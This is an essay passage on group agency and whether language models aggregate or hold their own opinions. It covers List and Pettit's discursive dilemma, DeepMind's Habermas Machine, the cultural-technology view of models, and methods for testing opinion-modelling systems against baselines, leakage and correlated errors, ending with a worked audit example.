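In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Philip Pettit use the discursive dilemma to explain how a group can have judgements of its own without being anything mysterious. They argue that a group's judgements depend on its members' judgements, but that the group's judgement on one proposition can depend on what its members think about others. To know how the court will rule on the builder's debt, we need to know what the judges think about the contract as well as the debt. The group's view on a question can therefore differ from the average of its members' views on that question.

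This is a good counterexample to the claim that a collective judgement can only be an average. But a clerk could derive the court's conclusion with a simple rule, so departing from the majority doesn't by itself make the court an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on the world accordingly. In his work on collective wisdom, he also uses a weaker notion, the proto-agent, which needs only judgements. An expert panel could qualify as a proto-agent, unlike a crowd of pedestrians.

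List argues that talk of what Microsoft wants could be more than shorthand for what its managers want, because social scientists can't explain the behaviour of some organisations without attributing beliefs and goals to them. Economists model firms as pursuing profit, for example, and scholars of international relations model states as rivals with strategies. If the best explanations require such goals, he argues, people have a provisional reason to accept that the goals are real. This reason doesn't extend to every joint activity, since a strike, for instance, makes sense as the actions of many individual workers. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List's account with Michael Tomasello's research on how humans evolved to coordinate their intentions, and asks in her subtitle whether groups really exist.

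List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with people in place of electronic hardware. He also thinks that AI systems can be distinct from human agents more straightforwardly than groups can. A company's attitudes depend wholly on those of its members, so it is harder to show that the company has views of its own. An AI system's designers only influence it causally, as parents influence a child who grows up to make their own decisions.

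Two companies could train language models on the same text and get models with different opinions, so a model's opinions don't follow from the writers' views alone. That doesn't show that the model is an intelligence in its own right, since a calculator is also distinct from its designers. List limits his claims to systems that operate fairly autonomously and make decisions with serious consequences, and he accepts that weaker systems may be best viewed as tools. A model that only estimates a mean rating is a tool, but one trained to search, use software and finish long tasks is harder to classify.

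### Whether a model resolves the contradiction or repeats it

A model that imitated the three judges perfectly, with equal weight on each, would answer the builder's case differently depending on how a user asked. If it answered all three questions in one document, it would continue as one of the judges, and its answers would be consistent. If the user asked each question in a separate conversation at a temperature of 1, each answer would be a fresh draw from a two-to-one mixture, and the three answers would contradict one another 13 times in 27, or 48% of the time. Near a temperature of 0, the model would give the majority's answer to each question, so the contradiction would appear every time. A low temperature would therefore make this model less consistent than the judges it imitates, even though it made the chess models stronger than their sources.

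Real chatbots don't imitate this neatly. A chatbot can also derive the conclusion from its earlier answers in a conversation, which is in effect the court's premise-based method. But if the user asks about the debt first, the chatbot might say no and then have to reject one of the premises. Whoever chooses the order of the questions may then influence the verdict, much as List warns that whoever chooses a group's premises can.

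The low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found in large models' preferences doesn't answer this question. Cycles are a problem for rankings, which List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) distinguishes from judgements on logically connected propositions. Arrow's impossibility theorem covers rankings but doesn't apply straightforwardly to these judgements. A model could rank 500 outcomes without a cycle and still accept p and accept q while rejecting "p and q".

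Repeating the contradiction is sometimes correct. A user who asks what the judges think should hear that most accept p, most accept q and most reject the conclusion, because all of that is true. A model that changed the answers to make them consistent would report the judges' views less accurately. A useful test would therefore ask the model what most of the judges think and, separately, how the court should rule. An intelligence that can do more than summarise should report the contradiction when answering the first question and resolve it when answering the second.

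### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes a statement for a group to adopt rather than only reporting opinions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating in ideal conditions would reach agreement, and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

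In a typical session, five people privately write short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the software uses these predictions to simulate an election. The five people then rank the resulting statements and write criticisms of their favourite. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, which the people rank again. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

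To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to write a competing statement, with a generous bonus for winning. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest advantage over writers who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words on average against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more logical. According to the paper's summary, the statements were also seen as fairer, but the raters saw no clear difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

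Groups moved closer together after using the system. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a four-to-one split counts as 60 percentage points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, but didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Views also converged when the human writer's statement won, so the format may matter more than whether a machine writes the statement.

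Tessler and colleagues also provide evidence on whether the statements are averages. They used software to place every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. About 96% of the statements fell within the range of the group's opinions. The researchers then modelled each statement as a weighted average of the majority's and the minority's positions. The minority's weight in the first drafts was 0.29, exactly its average share of the group, so the drafts were typically where the mean would be. After the criticisms, the minority's weight rose to 0.36. If the majority is at 8 on a ten-point line and the minority at 2, this moves the statement from about 6.3 to 5.8.

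So the positions the statements take are close to averages. But a statement also has wording, which averaging positions can't produce. A group split over the voting age might unite behind "lower it, but only after schools start teaching politics", even if none of its members had proposed that condition. The system also has people vote on whole statements rather than one claim at a time, which avoids the discursive dilemma as long as the winning statement doesn't contradict itself.

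The machine's designers gave it its only aim, which is to win endorsement. It doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. The group that uses the machine is a better candidate for a distinct agent, since List counts a deliberation procedure as one way for a group to form judgements. In two-thirds of the rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. But a group of five strangers who log off after an hour doesn't act on what its members agreed.

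The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. The share who wanted fewer people in prison, for instance, rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no clear link between these shifts and any slant in the machine's statements.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models support deliberation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic life. Tessler and colleagues concede part of this, since people who write privately to a machine never get to know one another. Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, object that research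 on using AI to aggregate opinions makes strong and often unstated assumptions about how democracy works. One such assumption might be that a divided public needs a statement most people can accept, when sometimes it needs a clear choice between two sides.

### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell and colleagues, who hold that models are cultural and social technologies, would accept much of this without calling any model an agent. They point out that a price, an election result or a figure for national income already goes beyond what any individual knows. Each is a "lossy" summary, which leaves out detail that nobody can recover from it. Central banks that managed the economy through a few key figures missed the trouble building up in housing before the 2008 crash. A summary can be useful, powerful and dangerous without having aims, even if no single person could have produced it.

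They also argue that models seem like agents because people find large systems hard to think about and turn them into characters. On this view, chatbots are the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, adds a theory from the anthropologist Scott Atran that human minds evolved to detect agents quickly and so find faces in clouds and voices in the wind. The theory could explain a mistaken impression that models are agents, but it can't show that the impression is mistaken, because people also detect agents that are really there, such as a dog or a burglar.

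The comparison with older institutions also supports more than one conclusion. *AI as Social Technology* holds that markets and bureaucracies lack anything that could reasonably count as intentionality. List holds that firms and states can be agents, as people ordinarily say they are. If he is right, a model's similarity to a market counts against its being an agent, but similarity to a government department might count in favour. The dispute then depends on whether the model has goals that help to explain what it does, which calling it a "social technology" doesn't settle.

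The more substantial argument, which Farrell calls "Gopnikism" after the psychologist Alison Gopnik, concerns contact with the world. Children experiment, notice what happens and revise their ideas, whereas a model learns from text that other people wrote after doing so. On this view, models pass on discoveries but are poor at making them. The mathematical results count against a strong version of this claim, as does training in which a model acts in a software environment and learns from the outcome. The claim is more plausible for discoveries about the physical world, which require observation. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't have such abilities one day.

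In *the difference between human and artificial intelligence*, Levine regards every chatbot answer as a summary of an unrepresentative group's views, since people who choose to write about a subject aren't typical. But he also suspects that developers scripted the hedged wording of ChatGPT's answer about Jesus, and scripted wording wouldn't come from that group.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the most detailed reply to the cultural-technology view, and they begin by defending it. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to the poet because a person wrote the original, even if the copier ran by accident. They argue that a model's new sentences can similarly get their meaning from human text, provided the model reliably preserves what makes that text intelligible. This also offers a way around Hattiangadi and Schoubye's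 argument that outputs mean nothing without intentions.

Lederman and Mahowald's objection comes from invented names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had used it for him before, so its reference can't have come from the training text. They say the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. On one philosophical theory, a system has beliefs and intentions whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well. If that theory is right, the example is evidence that models have them.

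They consider whether the reference could come from people instead, such as the raters, the developers, the user or the reader. They think the reader is the most promising candidate, but a reader can also make sense of words that the wind happens to form in sand, and those words refer to nothing.

The Marion Starlight example is weaker than it looks, because Starlight also wrote a famous pamphlet in defence of the third estate. That fits the Abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution, better than Robespierre. The model may have been adding plausible clues without having settled on anyone, like a player in twenty questions who answers without having chosen an object. A better test would ask many follow-up questions in separate copies of the conversation and check whether the answers all fit one person. List's position is more cautious than the theory that Lederman and Mahowald rely on, because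 he treats successful explanation as evidence of agency, not as the same thing.

### Why none of this shows that anyone can be harmed

Even if the invented names show intentions, the result would be modest. Lederman and Mahowald point out that rabbits and spiders also have beliefs and desires. But people usually think a rabbit can be harmed because it can feel pain, and neither accurate predictions nor consistent judgements are evidence that an aggregate can feel pain.

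Companies show that agency can exist without feeling. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List and other philosophers argue that in such cases the company itself should bear responsibility, for instance by losing assets or its permission to operate. This argument doesn't require believing that the company would suffer from the penalty, though the people who depend on it might.

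List tentatively extends this reasoning to AI. He thinks an artificial system could, under certain conditions, bear responsibility and hold limited rights, as companies do. He reserves a stronger moral status for conscious systems, meaning those that have experiences, and calls that possibility very hypothetical. Some philosophers, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, are more willing to attribute consciousness to groups. Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. But his argument depends on a theory of which physical systems have experiences, and we can't derive that theory from a country's success in pursuing its aims.

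The criteria also exclude some beings that can be harmed. A newborn baby can certainly be harmed, but it can't predict an election or make consistent judgements about contracts.

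## How to test a system that models opinion

People make at least four different claims about opinion-modelling systems: that a system predicts a group's average answer, that it represents the population, that it adds something to what the group's members know, and that it has views of its own. A good score on a test of one claim is weak evidence for the others. A score also means little without a simpler method's score to compare it with.

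| Claim | Measure | What the system has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts the average | Mean absolute error | A typical person estimating the same average, a tally of a few people's answers, last year's poll, a simple statistical model |
| It represents the population | Distance between predicted and real distributions, overall and by subgroup | Last year's distributions, or giving every subgroup the overall figure |
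| It adds something to the people it models | Error of people's pooled estimate, with and without the system | The pooled estimate alone |
| It has views of its own | Stability of its own answers across wordings | People who answer the same versions, and a program that repeats the majority view |

### What each measure leaves out

Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between predicted and real figures. Correlation and R² do not detect a constant error. None of these measures the spread of opinion. Measuring spread requires a distance between distributions, such as total variation distance.

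The choice of measure can determine the result. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, made digital twins of the 1,271 people who took a 2025 survey of Baltimore and the neighbouring county. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's profile and answers to 258 questions, and asked it to answer 22 questions from the 2026 survey, 21 of which had not appeared in the 2025 one. They ranked the questions in several ways, such as from the lowest mean answer to the highest, and compared the rankings based on the twins' answers with those based on the answers of 1,161 real residents. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

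Survey results contain chance variation, so even a perfect forecast would not score 1. To estimate the highest achievable score, the researchers split the real respondents into random halves and compared the two.

| Questions ranked by | Twins and residents | Two halves of the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| City minus county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
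| Black minus White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Full-time workers minus unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Conservatives minus liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The twins reproduced the differences between city and county about as well as the data allowed. They failed to reproduce the differences between conservatives and liberals, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems. The two groups differed so little on these mostly local questions that even the two halves of the real sample barely agreed on how they differed.

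The group rankings reflect which group gave the higher answers. When the researchers ranked the questions only by the size of the gap, the correlation fell to 0.48 for city and county and to about zero for race and employment. The twins therefore poorly predicted which questions would divide residents most. The distribution of the twins' answers also differed detectably from that of residents' answers on 20 of the 22 questions. For instance, 85% of the twins said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of residents.

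Bafna and colleagues recommend such simulations only for choosing which draft questions are worth a proper trial. A good ranking can reasonably be used for that, but it would not justify publishing the twins' answers as a poll.

### Choosing a baseline

Last year's poll is often the hardest baseline to beat. On 44 questions that appeared in both Baltimore surveys, the ranking of mean answers in 2025 correlated at 0.98 with the ranking in 2026. A simulation adds little on repeated questions like these and is more useful for new ones.

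For the 22 candidate questions, Bafna and colleagues tried two simple substitutes. One used the 2025 answers to the old question with the most similar wording, and the other averaged the old questions in the same part of the survey. Their correlations for mean answers were only 0.22 and 0.19, but these were weak baselines. The first matched questions by shared words, so it used how often people attend religious services to predict how often they walk. Even so, this first method ranked the variances better than the twins did, at 0.43 against 0.31.

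During an election campaign, last week's poll serves the purpose that last year's poll serves at other times. Almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign, other researchers had asked a range of models to predict what percentage of voters would say in an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of a candidate. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) compared those answers with five conventional polls.

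All nine model configurations in the comparison overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, or 10 to 15 points above the polls' average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. Internet access didn't reliably improve the predictions. The polls were close to an even split, so repeating the latest one would have been much more accurate than most of the models.

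For Donald Trump, the errors were smaller and depended on which poll was used for comparison. The models put his favourability above the figure in an ABC News/Ipsos poll of adults but below that in a Quinnipiac poll of likely voters, although both polls ran over the same five days. A tester therefore has to specify the population before calling a prediction too high or too low. The prompts were also about an exit poll in November rather than opinion on the day, but that difference can't plausibly explain predictions above 80%.

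Several configurations returned refusals or no usable percentages, so the study covers only those that produced forecasts. Parikh and colleagues also note that they measured the models' beliefs about the public, not the models' own preferences.

A simple statistical model is a useful baseline because it shows how much human data a language model can replace. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, call this the equivalent sample size, and define it as

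N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ e(LLM)

where e(LLM) is the language model's average error and e(N) is the average error of a conventional program trained on N real people. In a large US household survey, the equivalent sample size was about 20 people for predicting hourly wages and about 600 for predicting who owned a home. These figures also depend on the program, since a poor one needs more data to catch up and makes the language model look better.

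*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) measures how many simulated answers a researcher can count before the margin of error becomes misleadingly narrow. If that number is 50, a simulated poll of 10,000 people should be reported with the margin of error of a poll of 50.

### When the model has seen the answers

Leakage occurs when a model has had access to the answers to a test, usually because they were in its training data. The test may then measure memory instead of prediction. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on a 2022 survey, although the model's training data ran to October 2023, and acknowledges the risk of leakage.

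Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, measured how much leakage can distort a comparison. He asked 15 models for the probability that each of 208 statements was true. The statements came from Manifold Markets, a prediction market that uses play money, and covered events such as elections and government shutdowns. For the score, he used

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the statement turned out true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

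Most models were clearly more accurate about events that occurred before their training data ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, got 70% of those right and 44% of later ones. The average forecast of the five small models that Douven ran on a local computer had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of the ten models run by AI companies. On 94 questions whose outcomes came after every model's training data ended, the gap was only 8.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from second place to ninth, while Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models, rose from fourteenth to sixth. With so few questions, some of these changes in rank are probably due to chance.

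The simplest baseline, answering "50%" to every question, scores 0.25. All 15 individual models did worse than that on both sets of questions.

There are several ways to deal with leakage:

- **Use later events.** Douven's 94 questions are an example. This depends on knowing when a model's training data ended, which companies report only approximately.
- **Fix the forecasts in advance.** Bafna and colleagues publicly registered their predictions on 8 July 2026, before the survey began, and Verasight did something similar with its Senate forecasts. The answers in the favourability study also date from the campaign itself.
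- **Look for signs of recall.** When the results are already public, a tester can check whether the predictions are suspiciously exact. Powdthavee and Geiger reasoned that a model which had memorised their climate survey would give nearly exact figures for each country. This can detect a memorised table, but not a vague memory of an article about the survey's main finding.

Fixing the forecasts in advance also exposes changes that researchers make later. After registration, Bafna and colleagues corrected a coding error that had discarded valid answers to four questions. Without the correction, the correlation for mean answers was 0.62 instead of 0.71, and the result for employment missed the threshold they had set. They report both versions, so readers can judge the correction.

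Answers can also leak through the prompt. The 2026 survey repeated six questions about transport problems, and the twins' profiles contained their human counterparts' 2025 answers to them. Every twin with a valid earlier answer repeated it. Including these six questions would have raised the correlation for mean answers from 0.71 to 0.86 without the twins predicting anything. Copying can also produce large errors. Only one of the 22 questions had also appeared in 2025, and it asked whether people had opened a window in the past day. The twins repeated their counterparts' earlier answers, so they predicted 64%, but the figure in 2026 was 37.5%.

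### Why a crowd of models is small

A tester might hope to improve a forecast by averaging several models. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose there are n judges, each judge's errors have variance s², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors were independent, r would be 0 and the variance would be s²/n. The correlated judges are therefore worth only

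effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The statistician Leslie Kish developed this formula for surveys, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

If r is 0.49, which is within the range Strimling and colleagues found for errors about everyday norms, four models are equivalent to 4/2.47, or about 1.6, independent models. Twenty are equivalent to about 1.9. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so no number of such models is equivalent to more than about two independent ones. These estimates are too high if the models share a constant error, because r doesn't measure it.

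Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. Each model labelled pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct, so the models were in effect predicting a majority opinion about meaning.

On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine equally accurate but independent judges would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on about 9% of those.

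Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Having the models reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. By a rougher estimate, ten human labels were worth four to six independent ones.

A vote can also be less accurate than its best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper presents as evidence that the collective "knows" the answer. But this figure shows very little, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

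Averaging models can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, made from different models and prompts, to check product labels. They were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but together they outperformed each one alone. *Social Agents* had one model answer as many different personas and averaged the results. The average predicted reactions to advertisements, videos and webpages better than a single model's answer did, by up to 67% on simple judgements and up to 10% on harder ones. The comparison doesn't show whether the personas would beat the average of a few real people.

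Weighting the models can help too. On Douven's 94 later questions, a simple average of the 15 models scored 0.313 (lower is better). A formula that weighted each model using earlier questions scored 0.241, slightly better than always answering 50%. Douven attributes the improvement to differences between the models' errors, since the formula gave larger weights to models whose errors were less like the others'. Some of the improvement may come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious. But the formula also ranked true statements above false ones more often than the simple average did, which caution alone can't explain.

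### Crowds of people and models

To support the claim that a system adds something to people, a test should show that a group of people and models beats a group of people alone. If the mixed group also beats a group of models alone, the people are adding something too.

*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) compared 12 models with 925 human forecasters on 31 questions during a three-month tournament. The two crowds did not differ significantly in accuracy, but 31 questions were enough to detect only a fairly large difference. In a second study, GPT-4 and Claude 2 improved their forecasts by 17 to 28% after seeing the median human forecast. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

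A prediction market is a harder human baseline to beat, because traders respond to news and to one another. Douven compared the models' average with the market prices available in August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended. The market's Brier score was 0.132 and the models' was 0.266. The comparison probably favours the market somewhat, because some questions had already closed by then, at prices close to the outcome.

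In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts had 18 models judge whether news headlines were genuine, and compared them with people who had done the same task. Half of the headlines had been altered to swap the groups they described, so that a finding about men became one about women. The table gives the accuracy of groups of eight. The last column shows their accuracy when each member had a separate weight for each kind of headline, learned from past headlines.

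| Group of eight | Simple average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Models chosen at random | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Models with the best scores on a general test | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and the best-scoring models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

All the groups were the same size, so the mixed groups' advantage did not come from having more members. But with a simple average, adding people to randomly chosen models slightly lowered accuracy. Mixed groups did best with well-chosen models and weights that reflected whom to trust on each subject. Learning those weights requires past questions with known answers. Every simple average also scored below GPT-4o alone, which was right 72.1% of the time.

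### Testing for views of its own

The headline study also shows why a test of stability needs a human comparison. A headline and its swapped version make opposite claims, so someone who thinks one is probably genuine should think the other probably isn't. People often rated both versions about the same, especially for headlines about age or ethnicity. On this test, the models were more consistent than people overall, and six of them showed no such effect.

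The wording of the question still affected the models' accuracy, which fell considerably when the prompt asked how likely a headline was to be "fake" or "false" instead of "true". A tester who used only one kind of variation could conclude that models are steadier than people or that they are too sensitive to how a question is asked, depending on the kind.

Stability alone is not enough, because a program that repeats the majority view would also be stable. A tester also has to check whether hearing a poll result changes the system's own answers by itself.

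### A worked evaluation

Suppose a company offers a town council a system that predicts how residents will answer yes-or-no questions. Half the town's adults own their homes and half rent. Before the council surveys 4,000 residents about four proposals, the company gives its forecasts to an auditor. The figures are invented, and a real evaluation would need many more questions.

| Share in favour | Everyone: real | Everyone: forecast | Owners: real | Owners: forecast | Renters: real | Renters: forecast |
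|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New flats by the station | 50% | 52% | 30% | 47% | 70% | 57% |
| More cycle lanes | 44% | 46% | 40% | 32% | 48% | 60% |
| Higher parking fees | 30% | 27% | 36% | 21% | 24% | 33% |
| Longer library hours | 76% | 75% | 72% | 69% | 80% | 81% |

To test whether the system predicts the town's average, the auditor compares its mean absolute error with that of other methods. The system's errors for the whole town are 2, 2, 3 and 1 points, so its mean absolute error is 2.0 points.

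| Method | Mean absolute error, in points |
|---|---|
| The system | 2.0 |
| Statistical model using national polls and the town's age and housing figures | 4.0 |
| Last year's poll | 5.0 |
| Tally of 25 residents' answers, on average | 7.5 |
| One typical resident's estimate of the town's answers | 12.0 |
| Answering 50% every time | 13.0 |

The system beats them all. A tally would need about 350 residents to do as well on average, so the first claim passes.

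**Does it represent the population?** The system's eight forecasts for owners and renters are off by 9.75 points on average. Using its town-wide forecasts for both groups would have reduced the average error to 8.5 points, and using last year's figures for each group would have reduced it to 5.0. The system also predicts that renters support the parking fees more than owners do, when owners actually support them more. These errors nearly cancel out in the town's totals, so the first test missed them.

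**Does it add something to the people it models?** The auditor asks 200 residents to estimate how the whole town will answer each question. Their average estimates are 51%, 46%, 28% and 75%, with a mean absolute error of 1.5 points. Averaging these with the system's forecasts raises the error to 1.75 points. On every question, the system errs in the same direction as the residents' average and by at least as much, so giving it any weight makes the combined estimate worse. The system is much more accurate than a typical resident, but it doesn't improve on the average of all 200.

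**Does it have views of its own?** The auditor asks the system for its own opinion on each proposal in ten wordings. Of the 40 answers, 14 (35%) differ from its most common answer to that question. When residents answer the same versions, the figure is 12%. The auditor then mentions an invented poll in which 70% of residents support higher parking fees. The system switches from opposing the fees to supporting them, while hardly any residents change their minds.

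The company could truthfully advertise an average error of two points. But if the council used the system to find out who would object to the new flats, it would expect 47% of homeowners to support them, when only 30% do.
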